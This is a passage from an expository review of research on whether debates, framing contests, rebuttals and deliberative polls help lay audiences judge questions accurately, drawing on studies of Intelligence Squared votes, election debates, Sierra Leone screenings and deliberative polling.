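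Votes would drift toward an even split in this way if each side converted the same share of its opponents. Tabarrok doubted this explanation because, outside debating halls, nearly everyone ends up agreeing on many questions instead of splitting evenly. He suspected that people who called themselves undecided were lying. In one audience, nearly a third said they had no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, and most of them picked a side that same evening.

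Hanson guessed that hearing each side for half the time makes the two positions seem more equally plausible. That would be a serious problem for lay judges, because anyone who takes equal time as a sign that the evidence is evenly split will go wrong when it isn't. The vote totals can't distinguish this explanation from the others. The drift toward unpopular positions also looks less universal in Drutman's larger collection. It was strongest on science and technology, while on economics and politics, popular and unpopular positions were about equally likely to gain support.

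### Other ways for a vote to change

Some voters who switch sides in a debate may have changed how they read the motion rather than what they think about the issue. Caplan was on the losing side of a debate on the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere". At Econlib (2013), Caplan argued that many people first voted for the motion because they were friendly to immigration by American standards, then voted against it after learning during the debate that the speakers meant the words literally. Caplan admits that this theory is self-serving and offers only the evidence that it accurately describes the views of Caplan's debating partner. But the same shift could plausibly happen with any sweeping motion, and it would hurt the side defending the motion even if nobody's view of the issue had changed.

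Supporters of one side can also vote tactically, by choosing the other side first and switching to their real view at the end, which counts as a conversion. In an audience of 200, five people doing this would add 2.5 points to their side's change and take 2.5 from the opponents', moving the margin by 5 points. Before one debate at the Soho Forum, a New York series with the same voting system, the negative side published a newsletter post proposing this tactic. The negative side won by 2.43 points. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, the forum's director finds no evidence that the post affected the result, and expects tactical votes on the two sides to cancel out. Epstein still treats any margin below 5 points as a tie, which covers 14 of the forum's first 60 debates.

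Debate audiences are also self-selected. People who buy a ticket to a policy debate are probably more interested in policy than most people, and perhaps more open to persuasion. They may also share a political outlook. Mart (2020), in *Winning a Debate at The Soho Forum*, counted 23 debates there between a libertarian position and a non-libertarian one. The libertarian side won 16, lost 5 and drew 2. The audience may have been sympathetic, the libertarian speakers may have been better, or the motions may have favored them. The side opposing the motion also speaks last at the Soho Forum, and it won 22 of the 37 debates that had a winner.

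People with no settled view may also answer the same question differently an hour apart, with or without a debate in between. Suppose 500 people vote, 350 for and 150 against, and 100 of them answer afresh each time, with a 70 percent chance of choosing "for". About 21 people will then switch in each direction. The totals stay the same and nobody has persuaded anybody, yet the "for" side appears to have converted 14 percent of its opponents while losing only 6 percent of its supporters. This may partly explain why popular sides do so well on O'Connell's conversion score.

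A control group, such as a random part of the audience asked to vote twice before the speakers began, would show how much of the movement is of this kind. Neither Drutman nor O'Connell had such a comparison, so their figures mix the effect of argument with the effects of anything else that can happen between two votes.

Even if the vote measured the effect of argument perfectly, it would not show whether the audience's views had become more accurate. Many motions, like the one on breaking up the big banks, depend partly on values. Others, such as a 2007 motion about global warming, depend largely on facts, but the organizers score the vote the same way whichever side the facts favour. The vote also misses some effects a debate may have. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded the series, told Drutman that people who voted the same way twice often said they had been surprised to find the other side's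 arguments respectable.

### Televised election debates

Election debates give researchers better comparisons, because pollsters interview large samples of voters throughout a campaign, not just people who came to watch. Le Pennec and Pons (2019), in *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, combined surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017. Respondents said before the election how they intended to vote, and afterwards how they had voted. If the two answers matched, the person had probably decided by the first interview.

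Sixty days before an election, 71 percent of respondents named the candidate or party they later reported voting for. By the last day, that share had risen 17 points to 88 percent. Le Pennec and Pons conclude that between 17 and 29 percent of voters make up their minds in the last two months. Debates could therefore have influenced many voters, and about 65 percent of respondents said they had watched one.

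To find the effect of the debates themselves, Le Pennec and Pons examined 56 of them in 31 elections. They compared people interviewed in the days just after a debate with people interviewed on the day it took place, most of whom answered before it began. Voters become more decided as any election approaches, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. At the average pace of those two months, a week's delay alone adds about 2 points. Because the debates took place anywhere from 5 to 44 days before the vote, someone interviewed 20 days before one election, just after a debate, could be compared with someone interviewed 20 days before another election, when no debate had just taken place.

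The debates had no detectable effect on whether people had reached their final choice. The share who had reached it fell by an estimated 0.7 points over the following three days, which was not statistically significant. The data rule out a rise of more than 0.5 points, which would be at most 3 percent of the movement over the whole two months. Le Pennec and Pons also found no reliable effect among people who had watched, among young or less educated voters, in close races, or after the first debate of a campaign. There was some sign that the parties' support fluctuated more in the days after a debate, by 1.4 points a day, but this did not bring voters any closer to their final choice.

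This seems to contradict the 10-point swings at Intelligence Squared. Timing may explain part of the difference. Le Pennec and Pons describe a laboratory study by Fridkin and others in which 145 people watched the last presidential debate of 2004 and their opinions of the candidates changed considerably right afterwards. The multi-country surveys interviewed people one to three days after a debate and found no similar change. An Oxford-style audience votes again as soon as the closing speeches end, when any effect is likely to be largest, and nobody polls it again the following week. The questions also differ. Someone choosing a president has often supported a party for years, whereas someone voting on college football may be considering the question for the first time.

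### Screened debates in Sierra Leone

*Debates* (Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster, 2018) reports a randomized experiment in Sierra Leone which found that election debates can change votes. Before the 2012 parliamentary elections, a media organization working with the researchers filmed debates between the candidates in 14 constituencies. The moderator asked every candidate the same four policy questions, including what their top priority for government spending was and how they planned to use the public money that each member of parliament controls. Over the five weeks before the election, a mobile cinema showed the films at 112 polling centres chosen at random from 224, and the other 112 served as the control group. In an exit poll, 82 percent of respondents at the centres with screenings said they had attended one, compared with 4 percent at the control centres.

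| | No screening | Estimated effect of a screening |
|---|---|---|
| Could name the spending priority of the candidate from one main party, the SLPP | 14% | +15 points |
| Knew roughly how much public money a member of parliament controls | 3.4% | +14 points |
| Voted for a candidate who shared their own top spending priority | 42.5% | +9 points |
| Official vote share of the candidate whom experts judged the debate's winner | 62% | +3.5 points |

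The gains in knowledge had lasted one to five weeks by the time of the exit poll. The effect on votes is smaller but comes from official returns, so it does not depend on people reporting their votes honestly. To decide who had won each debate, Bidwell and colleagues used a panel of 25 people from government and civil society, who watched the films and scored the answers. This tests judgment better than an Oxford-style vote does, because it measures how well the candidates debated separately from whom the audience supported. It still does not test accuracy, because the better debater may not make the better legislator.

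The match between voters' priorities and those of their chosen candidate comes closer to measuring whether a debate helps people choose better by their own standards. A voter who cares most about schools, for example, may learn from a debate which candidate would put schools first. But the match would also improve if voters simply adopted the priorities of a candidate they already favoured. Bidwell and colleagues had hoped to separate these two explanations but could not, because they had not asked the control group about its policy views beforehand.

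The largest effect was a gain of about 19 points for the locally unpopular candidate, in the small part of the sample where the audience thought that candidate had won the debate. The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 11 points, and Bidwell and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance. It still fits the idea that voters respond to what surprises them. Where the favourite debated better, most people already planned to vote for the favourite.

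Besides showing a debate, a screening drew a crowd of a couple of hundred people who could discuss what they had seen, and the candidates responded by visiting those communities more often and handing out more gifts. Bidwell and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment using tablets in people's homes. Some people watched the whole debate, some heard a radio-style summary of the candidates' policies and qualifications, and others watched a five-minute film of the candidates chatting about their families and hobbies. The summary taught people nearly as much as the full debate, but only the debate brought voters' choices closer to their own policy priorities. The debate also raised votes for its winner by about 6 points, but the standard error was 4 points, so the evidence for this effect is weak.

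So knowing the facts was not enough to change people's votes, and Bidwell and colleagues conclude that voters also needed to see the candidates' personalities. This leaves open whether debate helps people judge substance. Voters may have learned about the candidates' competence by watching them answer the same question, or they may have responded to charm.

### How much did voters already know?

Bidwell and colleagues offer a model of why a debate should matter more in some places than in others. A voter starts with an expectation of how the candidates compare and then sees a debate, which is an imperfect sign of their true quality. The weight a rational voter gives to the debate is

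weight = (uncertainty before the debate) ÷ (uncertainty before the debate + unreliability of the debate as a sign),

with both quantities measured as variances. Suppose the unreliability is 3. A voter who knows little about the candidates, with an uncertainty of 9, gives the debate a weight of 0.75. A voter who has followed them for years, with an uncertainty of 1, gives it a weight of 0.25. If a candidate does 8 points better than expected, the first voter's opinion rises by 6 points and the second's by 2.

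Voters in Sierra Leone had little information besides the debates. Fewer than one household in ten owned a television, about 70 percent of adults could not read, and only one voter in four could name a single duty of a member of parliament. In the elections that Le Pennec and Pons studied, by contrast, voters received a growing stream of news, advertising and conversation. A 90-minute debate added little to this, and anything important in it would also reach people who hadn't watched. In Drutman's figures for staged debates, the largest swings likewise came on the subjects that audiences probably knew least about.

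But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Le Pennec and Pons found no effect even on young and less educated voters, who were the most likely to make up their minds late in the campaign. Bidwell and colleagues also cite coordinated studies by Dunning and others of information campaigns in six developing-country elections, which found no overall effect on how people voted. Scarce information seems to make it possible for a debate to have an effect, but doesn't guarantee one. The two debate studies also differed in setting and in what they measured. In Sierra Leone, the candidates were seeking a local seat, people often watched in a crowd, and Bidwell and colleagues measured support for whoever had debated better. Le Pennec and Pons studied contests for president or prime minister and measured whether voters had settled on a final choice.

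### When opposing messages compete

None of these studies separates the effect of hearing an argument from the effect of hearing its rival, but experiments on framing do. A frame presents an issue by stressing one consideration over others. For example, a proposed limit on building can be framed as saving open countryside or as raising house prices. In a typical experiment, each participant reads a single frame and then gives an opinion. Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued that this resembles politics very little, because citizens usually hear from both sides. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they gave some participants frames from one side and others frames from both, on managing urban growth and on whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. They also varied how often a frame appeared and how strong it was, based on how compelling other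 people had found it beforehand.

A frame's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated. When people read two strong opposing frames, the effects tended to cancel out, leaving opinion near that of people who had read neither. A strong frame usually prevailed over a weak one. A later experiment by the same researchers, published in 2010, separated the opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the last message they heard, because the earlier one had faded. A debate audience hears both sides in one sitting, which avoids much of that problem.

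Amsalem and Zoizner (2022) combined 138 framing experiments in *Real, but Limited*. They found medium-sized effects on political attitudes overall, small effects when frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. They see this as good news about citizens, because it suggests that politicians can influence them only within limits.

A strong frame in these experiments is one that people find compelling, and a false claim can be compelling. When two equally strong frames compete, people end up roughly where they began. This is encouraging evidence of resistance to manipulation, but weaker evidence of good judgment. Competition protects people whose first opinion was sound, but it also keeps a true one-sided message from correcting people who were wrong.

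## Do the better arguments win staged debates?

Intelligence Squared publishes a transcript, a recording and the votes for each debate, so researchers can look for what the winners did differently. Several groups have trained statistical models to predict which side won. All of them rely on the official result, which has the weaknesses described above.

### Answering the other side

Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed 108 debates held between 2006 and 2015. For each side, they found the 20 words that best distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", one side's words included "debt" and "boomer", and the other's included "economy" and "volunteer". Zhang and colleagues then measured how often each side used its own words and its opponents' words once the discussion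 began.

Both sides came to use their own words less and their opponents' words more. The winners dropped their own words slightly more than the losers did, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve. The evidence for a difference between winners and losers is stronger for words introduced during the discussion. In a typical debate, there were about ten cases in which one side introduced a new word and the other then used it at least twice. The winners took up more of their opponents' new words than the losers did.

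One explanation is that the losers controlled the agenda but gained nothing by it, and another is that the winners were disputing what their opponents said. Three people read a sample of 50 cases in which a debater took up an opponent's word. In 13 of them, the two sides had used the same word for different things. In the other 37, debaters usually argued with their opponent's point, challenging it in 26 cases and supporting it in 7, with 4 unclear. But Zhang and colleagues do not report whether winners challenged more often than losers, so their picture of the winner as the better rebutter is partly an inference from word counts.

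They then tested whether these patterns could predict who won. After leaving out three ties, they predicted the winner of each of the remaining 105 debates with a model trained on the other 104. The model was right 63 percent of the time, or 65 percent when it used only the most informative patterns. A model that counted each side's applause and laughter was right 60 percent of the time. The gap between 60 and 65 percent is only about five debates, which is too small to conclude that engagement predicts the winner better than applause and laughter do. Models that used the number of words or turns did no better than chance.

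It is also uncertain whether engaging with opponents causes a side to win. A team with good replies will probably reply more often, so engagement may be a sign of a stronger case. The starting vote could also matter, because speakers who face a hostile audience may spend more time on the majority's arguments, and the official score already tends to favour those speakers. Zhang and colleagues did not include the starting vote among their predictors, so they could not rule this out.

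### Measuring the strength of an argument

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate what each side argued from how it spoke. In one of their examples, from a debate on abolishing the death penalty, a speaker for abolition says that 4.1 percent of people convicted of capital crimes are innocent, and asks whether anyone would accept that error rate in flying. An opponent replies that an innocent prisoner is more likely to die in prison under a life sentence than under a death sentence. The reply is reasoned, but Wang and colleagues suspected that wrongful convictions are a better topic for abolitionists, however skilfully each side handles it.

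They had no independent measure of which topics were strong, so their model inferred it from 118 debates as follows:

1. A program sorts the sentences of each debate into topics, about 14 on average.
2. It labels each topic as strong or weak for each side. As a first guess, it assumes that a side is strong on the topics it talks about most.
3. Using these labels, it finds the features of language that best separate winners from losers. The features include questions, numbers, emotional words and replies to the other side.
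4. It revises the labels in light of those features, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the results settle.

For a new debate, the program has to choose the labels from the language alone. It looks for the labels that would give each side its best score and predicts a win for the side that scores higher.

Strength in this sense depends partly on winning. The model labels a topic as strong if doing so helps to reproduce the audience's votes, so a false argument that delighted audiences would count as strong. Wang and colleagues report that 59.5 percent of the winners' topics were strong, compared with 54.5 percent of the losers'. However, they calculated these figures after training the model on all the debates, including the results, so winners would probably have a somewhat higher percentage even if the labels meant nothing.

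Two other results are less circular. When Wang and colleagues predicted each debate from the others, the full model was right 73.7 percent of the time (87 debates), compared with 66.1 percent (78 debates) for a standard model that used the same language features without the strength labels. The improvement suggests that the labels capture something real, although the full model's accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 73.7 percent depending on the first guess and the constraints on the labels.

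Wang and colleagues also asked three people to judge the arguments in 20 of the debates without knowing who had won. They rated the winners' arguments strong on 44.4 percent of the topics that made sense to them, and the losers' on 30.1 percent. All three found more strong topics on the winning sides. They often disagreed about particular topics, with an agreement score of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

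The raters' judgments are the best evidence here that audiences respond to the content of a debate, because the raters read the arguments without seeing the speakers perform. But they judged how strong the arguments seemed, and nobody checked whether the 4.1 percent figure or any other claim was true. A misleading statistic that impressed the audience could also have impressed the raters.

### Voice, looks and prior beliefs

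Delivery also predicts the winner. Brilman and Scherer (2015), in *A Multimodal Predictive Model of Successful Debaters*, measured speakers' voices, facial expressions and choice of words in recordings of 30 debates. They used only the opening and closing statements, not the discussion in which Zhang and colleagues had found their clearest pattern. Winners varied their pitch more and showed less joy. Brilman and Scherer report that a model combining all their measures predicted the winning team with 85 percent accuracy. The model got 22 debates right and one wrong, and produced no prediction for the other seven, which they counted as half right. They had also excluded the six closest debates, which made the task easier.

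| Study | Debates predicted | What the model used | Winners predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 105 | Applause and laughter | 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 105 | Use of own and opponents' points | 63–65% |
| Wang and colleagues | 118 | Features of language | 66% |
| Wang and colleagues | 118 | Features of language and inferred strength | 74% |
| Brilman and Scherer | 30, without the closest | Voice, face and choice of words | 73%, or 85% with undecided cases as half right |

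The table can't show whether style matters more than substance, because the sets of debates differ. Style and substance also probably go together, since a speaker with a good case may well sound more confident. The habits that Brilman and Scherer identified are uncertain too. They compared winners and losers on about 120 features, so around six would differ at the usual level of significance by chance. Eighteen did, so some of the differences are probably real, but we can't tell which.

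Paxton and Dale (2014), in *Leveraging Linguistic Content and Debater Traits to Predict Debate Outcomes*, examined whether speakers' looks were related to who won. About 95 students rated photographs of each of the 229 speakers in 48 debates. Attractive speakers were more likely to be on the winning side if they argued for the motion, but on the losing side if they argued against it. Paxton and Dale emphasize that the labels "for" and "against" are arbitrary, because the organizers could have worded each motion the opposite way. They conclude that the labels affect how audiences see the speakers.

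The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Paxton and Dale treated more than 6,000 speaking turns as separate observations, but there were only 48 results, so the effective sample is much smaller than 6,000. The labels may not be entirely arbitrary either, since many motions propose a change, such as breaking up the big banks, and people who argue for change may differ from those who argue against it.

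None of these models includes what individual listeners believed beforehand. Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie studied this in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2018), using a website where members debated in writing and other members voted on who had done better. Many voters had stated their political and religious views on their profiles. They found that these views explained voters' choices better than the debaters' language did. Intelligence Squared's before-and-after vote reduces this problem by measuring change, but a listener's beliefs may still influence which arguments change their mind.

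### A debate against the scientific mainstream

These studies explain who won, but none compares the winners with an independent standard of who was right. Expert consensus can serve as a rough standard. On 14 March 2007, Intelligence Squared held a debate in New York on a subject with such a consensus. The motion was "Global warming is not a crisis". According to Monroe, in *Around the Pier*, the novelist Michael Crichton and the scientists Richard Lindzen and Philip Stott spoke for it. Three climate scientists, Richard Somerville, Brenda Ekwurzel and Gavin Schmidt, spoke against it.

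*Standing the Heat* (Antle, 2007) reports that before the debate, about 30 percent of the audience supported the motion, 57 percent opposed it and 13 percent were undecided. Afterwards, 46 percent supported it and 42 percent opposed it, so the opposing side, which was closer to mainstream climate science, lost its majority.

The losers blamed the format. Somerville told Monroe that "formal debates are a poor way to explore complicated technical issues". Schmidt wrote on RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, that the other side had told more entertaining stories and there was too little time to rebut so many spurious points. Crichton had got a good response by mocking liberals who fly in private jets. These explanations come from people who had just lost, but the difficulty they describe is real, because a misleading claim may take one sentence to make and several minutes to refute.

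The vote is weak evidence that the audience moved away from the truth, because the motion was not only about facts. Crichton said in his opening statement that the globe was warming and that human beings affect the climate. Revkin (2007), in *Global Meltdown*, wrote that the two sides mostly disagreed about the value of cutting emissions quickly and aggressively. Crichton argued that poverty and dirty water were more urgent. Somerville defined a crisis as a decisive turning point, not a catastrophe. A listener could have accepted everything climate scientists agreed on and still voted for the motion, either because other problems seemed more pressing or because "crisis" seemed the wrong word.

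The swing was also not unusually large. The 16-point gain was close to the median of 15.3 points that Drutman found for motions about science and technology, though Antle, an editor at the conservative magazine *The American Spectator*, called it stunning. The climate scientists' early lead was a disadvantage under the official score because they had more supporters to lose. But if both sides had won over the same share of their opponents, Crichton's side could have finished ahead only if more than half of each side had switched. It did finish slightly ahead, so it was probably the more persuasive side that evening.

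A second debate had a similar result. In December 2009, the Canadian series Munk Debates staged a debate on the motion that climate change is "mankind's defining crisis" and demands a commensurate response (*Climate Change Debate*, 2009). Support fell from 61 to 53 percent, according to Blue and Green Tomorrow. Equal persuasion could account for the whole change here, because support would also have fallen to 53 percent if there were no undecided voters and each side had converted 36 percent of the other's supporters. This motion, too, was partly about priorities.

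The 2007 organizers could have learned more by asking the audience a factual question about a specific claim before and after the debate. For example, Schmidt reports that Lindzen told the audience global warming had stopped in 1998, an argument that even Crichton later admitted was weak. Comparing the audience's answers about this claim would have shown whether the debate made them more accurate on that point.

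### Does rebuttal protect an audience?

In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) staged discussions about a vaccine, keeping the speakers and their arguments the same and varying only whether anyone replied. Their work builds on six online experiments, with 1,773 participants in total, that two of them published the year before.

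Five of those six experiments were about vaccination against an invented disease called dysomeria, and the other was about action on climate change. All participants heard or read arguments from a speaker who rejected the scientific position. Some heard or read no reply, while others got one from a defender of the science, who answered with facts, exposed the misleading technique the first speaker had used, or did both. For example, when the first speaker demanded that a vaccine be 100 percent safe, the defender could describe its safety record or point out that no medical product could meet that demand.

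The table shows the combined effects in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Attitude towards the recommended behaviour | Intention to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Change from before the discussion to after | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Effect of a factual reply | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Effect of exposing the technique | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Extra effect of using both replies instead of one | +0.14, not significant | +0.09, not significant |

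A reply defending the scientific position helped, and it did not backfire even among people who already distrusted vaccines, who seemed to benefit most. But in five of the six experiments, participants who heard a reply still usually ended up less favourable to the scientific position than they had been at the start. The side with the evidence therefore did better by joining the discussion than by staying away, but no discussion at all would have been better still.

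Exposing a technique worked in these experiments, but Gavin Schmidt thought it had gone badly in New York. He had told the audience that his opponents were using an argument about cosmic rays to fool them, and concluded that nobody likes to hear this. The defender in the experiments explained what was wrong with the demand for perfect safety without suggesting that listeners had been gullible. That difference might help explain the contrasting results, but a live audience also differs from an online sample in many other ways.

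Schmid and colleagues repeated the main result in three laboratory experiments with 887 people, nearly all students, who watched a mock television discussion. The discussion again made participants less favourable to vaccination, and a rebuttal reduced this effect. Rebuttal accounted for 6 to 12 percent of the variation in how much attitudes changed, after allowing for the other factors in the experiments.

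These studies come closer to measuring accuracy than an Oxford-style vote does, because the experimenters decided in advance which side had the science behind it. In two of the experiments, Schmid and colleagues also asked whether participants believed the vaccine was safe and effective, and a rebuttal protected those beliefs too. The studies still have two important limits. Participants had first learned that vaccination was recommended, so any objection was likely to lower their confidence somewhat. The defender of the science also always had the last word, so the experiments did not test what happens when the other speaker answers back.

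This makes the results consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues, since in both a side does better when it responds to what its opponent has said. But neither set of results shows that replying helps the side that is right more than the side that is wrong, and argument would make lay judges more accurate only if it did.

### Can hearing both sides hide a consensus?

A listener who can't follow the science could still ask what most experts think, but they can't learn this from a debate, which has the same number of speakers on each side whether the experts are evenly split or almost unanimous. Critics of journalism use the term "false balance" for equal treatment of positions with very unequal support.

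Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people can correct for false balance. All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. The comments made people worse at distinguishing issues on which the panel largely agreed from issues on which it was divided, despite having the exact counts. Readers of the comments were about a third less likely to think there was a consensus, according to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*.

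This experiment has a right answer, unlike most of the evidence from staged debates, because the count shows how far the experts agreed. Hearing from both sides made people's impression of that agreement less accurate. The topics were economic questions and film reviews, according to the University of Waterloo, so strong feelings about climate change or vaccines can't explain the result.

Other researchers have found the same effect with climate change. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) gave people news coverage that treated climate scientists and their critics as equals. Readers then perceived less agreement among scientists, especially if they supported free markets. In three further experiments, Imundo (2021) found that contrarian views reduced perceived consensus even when the mainstream view appeared beside them, whether or not the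 contrarian was an expert.

Schmid and colleagues tested whether adding speakers to the better-supported side protects the audience. They compared discussions with three guests on each side to discussions with five defenders of the science and one opponent. Across three experiments, they found no evidence that the five-to-one majority helped, even when every guest spoke. But each side made the same arguments however many guests it had, so the balance of argument did not change. The experiments therefore tested the effect of the number of speakers, not Hanson's idea that giving each side equal time makes both positions seem equally plausible.

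Warning the audience about false balance worked better. Before the discussion, some participants in two of the experiments read a short explanation of false balance that did not say whether the coming programme suffered from it. The warning reduced the damage to people's intention to get vaccinated, but by less than a rebuttal did. It protected their general attitude to the vaccine in only one of the two experiments. A reminder of what most experts believe can also help. Northwestern University (2022) reports that Imundo and a colleague found that such a reminder reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change.

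Listeners can't tell from a general warning which side deserves less weight, and they could use it to dismiss a legitimate minority. A reminder of the expert consensus identifies that side, but a moderator can give one only if the experts have reached a view and the moderator knows it. On a question the experts have not settled, the audience has only the arguments to go on.

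## Do deliberative polls make people better informed or only change their minds?

A debate audience hears both sides for an hour or two and then votes. In a deliberative poll, people also read a briefing, question experts and spend a weekend discussing the subject with strangers. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method because many people who answer ordinary polls have barely thought about the question. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, argues that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it knew more and thought harder. This implies that people's final opinions are better than their initial ones, which is harder to show than that their opinions changed.

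### How a deliberative poll works

The first deliberative poll, on what to do about crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 people from a random sample of British voters and invited them to a weekend at a hotel, with expenses paid and a fee of £50. Of these, 301 attended.

| Step | What happened in Manchester | Adversarial or cooperative? |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | People answered questions about crime policy and a short factual quiz | Neither |
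| Briefing | Participants received a booklet with the arguments for and against the main proposals | Neither, though it covered both sides |
| Small groups | Participants talked for 5½ hours in random groups of about 15, each with a moderator | Cooperative |
| Experts | Participants questioned a balanced panel for 3 hours | Adversarial |
| Politicians | Participants questioned MPs from the three main parties for 2 hours | Adversarial |
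| Second survey | Participants answered the policy and quiz questions again | Neither |

The politicians, and to some extent the experts, had a side to defend and could answer each other, although the participants chose the questions. In the small groups, nobody had to win, and the moderators helped make sure that participants heard competing arguments. Unlike juries, the groups did not have to agree on anything. Participants spent about half their working time in these groups, so comparing the two surveys can't show how much the adversarial sessions contributed to any changes in their answers.

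Attendees closely resembled those who stayed at home, except that on five of the eight quiz questions they were already 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer.

### What participants learned about crime

The table shows the share of participants who answered correctly.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe (true) | 50% | 80% |
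| Britain has more prisoners serving life than all the other European Community countries combined (true) | 20% | 58% |
| A local magistrate's court can hold a jury trial (false) | 58% | 68% |
| British courts can sentence a murderer to death (false) | 85% | 80% |
| Average of three questions about British politics in general | 50% | 49% |

Participants learned a good deal about prisons, but their general political knowledge did not measurably improve. Luskin and colleagues also found a significant shift in the average answer to 35 of 52 opinion questions. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for a suspect's right to silence rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Average support for the death penalty hardly changed, going from 3.80 to 3.79, although 42 percent of participants gave a different answer the second time.

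The two facts that spread most among participants both help the case against longer sentences. Prison may seem not to work if Britain already imprisons more people than its neighbours and crime is still rising, although a country with more crime would also tend to have more prisoners. The quiz had no question about facts that support longer sentences, such as how many burglaries a persistent burglar commits in a year outside prison. The results are therefore evidence that participants learned something, but not that they learned equally from both sides.

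The Manchester poll had no control group. The later National Issues Convention, held in the United States in 1996, had two, and most of the participants' changes in opinion remained significant when researchers compared them with changes among people who had stayed at home. Eight regional American polls on electricity supply also had broadly the same results as one another, although the participants and most of the speakers were different. One unusually persuasive speaker is therefore unlikely to have caused the changes, but something common to all eight polls could have, such as the way the organizers framed the subject.

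By the time Luskin and colleagues wrote, there had been 18 deliberative polls. They report that participants learned a significant amount in every one, and that average opinion shifted on most questions, but they give no combined figures. They also helped create the method, and the research centre that Fishkin and Luskin ran received fees from its trademark.

### Separating the discussion from the preparation

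People start preparing for a deliberative poll as soon as they accept the invitation. They read the briefing, follow the news more closely and talk to their families. An ordinary before-and-after comparison counts all of this as part of the effect.

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues found a way to separate the effects of discussion from those of preparation. In March 2002, they brought together 132 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns to discuss whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. They randomly chose eight of the 16 small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon. The other eight did the reverse. Everyone answered a survey by telephone before the event, then again between the two sessions and at the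 end of the weekend.

By the second survey, all participants had received the same invitation and briefing, but each had formally discussed only one topic. Any difference between the two halves should therefore come from the morning session. The opinion scales in the table run from −1 to 1.

| Change from the first survey to the second | Had discussed this topic | Had discussed the other topic |
|---|---|---|
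| Revenue sharing: opinion moved towards voluntary sharing and away from local control | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Airport: opinion moved towards ending passenger flights and away from expanding them | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Correct answers about revenue sharing | +40 points | +6 points |
| Correct answers about the airport | +16 points | +9 points |

On revenue sharing, the morning's discussion accounted for essentially all of the shift in opinion. When the other half of the participants discussed it that afternoon, they moved by 0.32 and caught up. On the airport, the difference between the two halves could have been chance, and neither half moved significantly afterwards. Most of the change on the airport therefore seems to have come from the briefing and from conversations at home.

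Farrar and colleagues think the results differed between the topics because people already knew more about the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on its expansion in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. This fits the evidence from staged debates and from Sierra Leone, where argument also moved people most when they had little other information. But two topics can differ in many ways, so the explanation is still a guess. The quiz also had only two questions on each topic.

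The random order gives good evidence that the session on revenue sharing both taught people about it and changed their views. But each session combined a small-group discussion with questions to competing experts, so the experiment can't show whether the cooperative or the adversarial part mattered more. It also can't show that people changed their views because of what they learned, since the session could have caused the learning and the change in views separately.

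### Did learning change their minds?

Luskin and colleagues argue that learning was at least partly responsible for the changes in participants' views. In the Manchester data, participants who finished with higher quiz scores had moved further in the same direction as everyone else on four of five groups of policies. For example, support for harsher punishment fell by an average of 6 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who started near the average for their small group, the estimates imply a fall of about 9 points for those who finished with all seven quiz answers right and 1 point for those who finished with none.

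Luskin and colleagues measured learning by people's final quiz scores rather than by how much their scores improved, because someone who starts with seven correct answers can't improve on the quiz however much they learn. This is a reasonable objection to measuring improvement, but the final score is also high for people who knew a lot before the weekend. They may follow arguments more easily or pay more attention, and might have changed their views more even if they had learned nothing that a quiz could measure.

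In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) looked for the same link in Europolis, a three-day event held near Brussels shortly before the European Parliament elections of June 2009. The event brought together 348 people from across the European Union to discuss immigration and climate change. A control group of 729 other people did not attend. The table shows average opinions on scales from 0 to 10.

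| | April | On arrival | At the end | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration: participants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 |
| Favourable to immigration: control group | 5.08 | – | – | 5.10 |
| Climate action over economic growth: participants | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 |
| Climate action over economic growth: control group | 5.56 | – | – | 5.80 |

After adjusting for age, education, politics and other differences, Sanders estimates that participation moved opinion by about 0.4 points on each scale. On climate change, participants had already moved that far by the time they arrived. They moved further during the event, but by August they had returned to their views on arrival. As with the New Haven airport, the preparation may have mattered more in the long run than the discussion.

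Sanders then tested five explanations for the changes:

- **Selection.** People who agree to attend may be readier to change their minds. Participants were better educated and more interested in politics than the control group, but the effect remained when Sanders gave more weight to participants who were typical of the controls.
- **Knowledge.** Participants' scores on a six-question quiz improved, but those who improved more did not change their views more.
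- **Quality of discussion.** Groups that rated their own discussions highly did not change more than other groups.
- **Conformity.** People did not consistently move towards the average view of their small group.
- **Clear arguments.** Participants rated how far the experts, the politicians, the briefing and informal conversations had clarified their thinking. These ratings did not reliably predict who changed.

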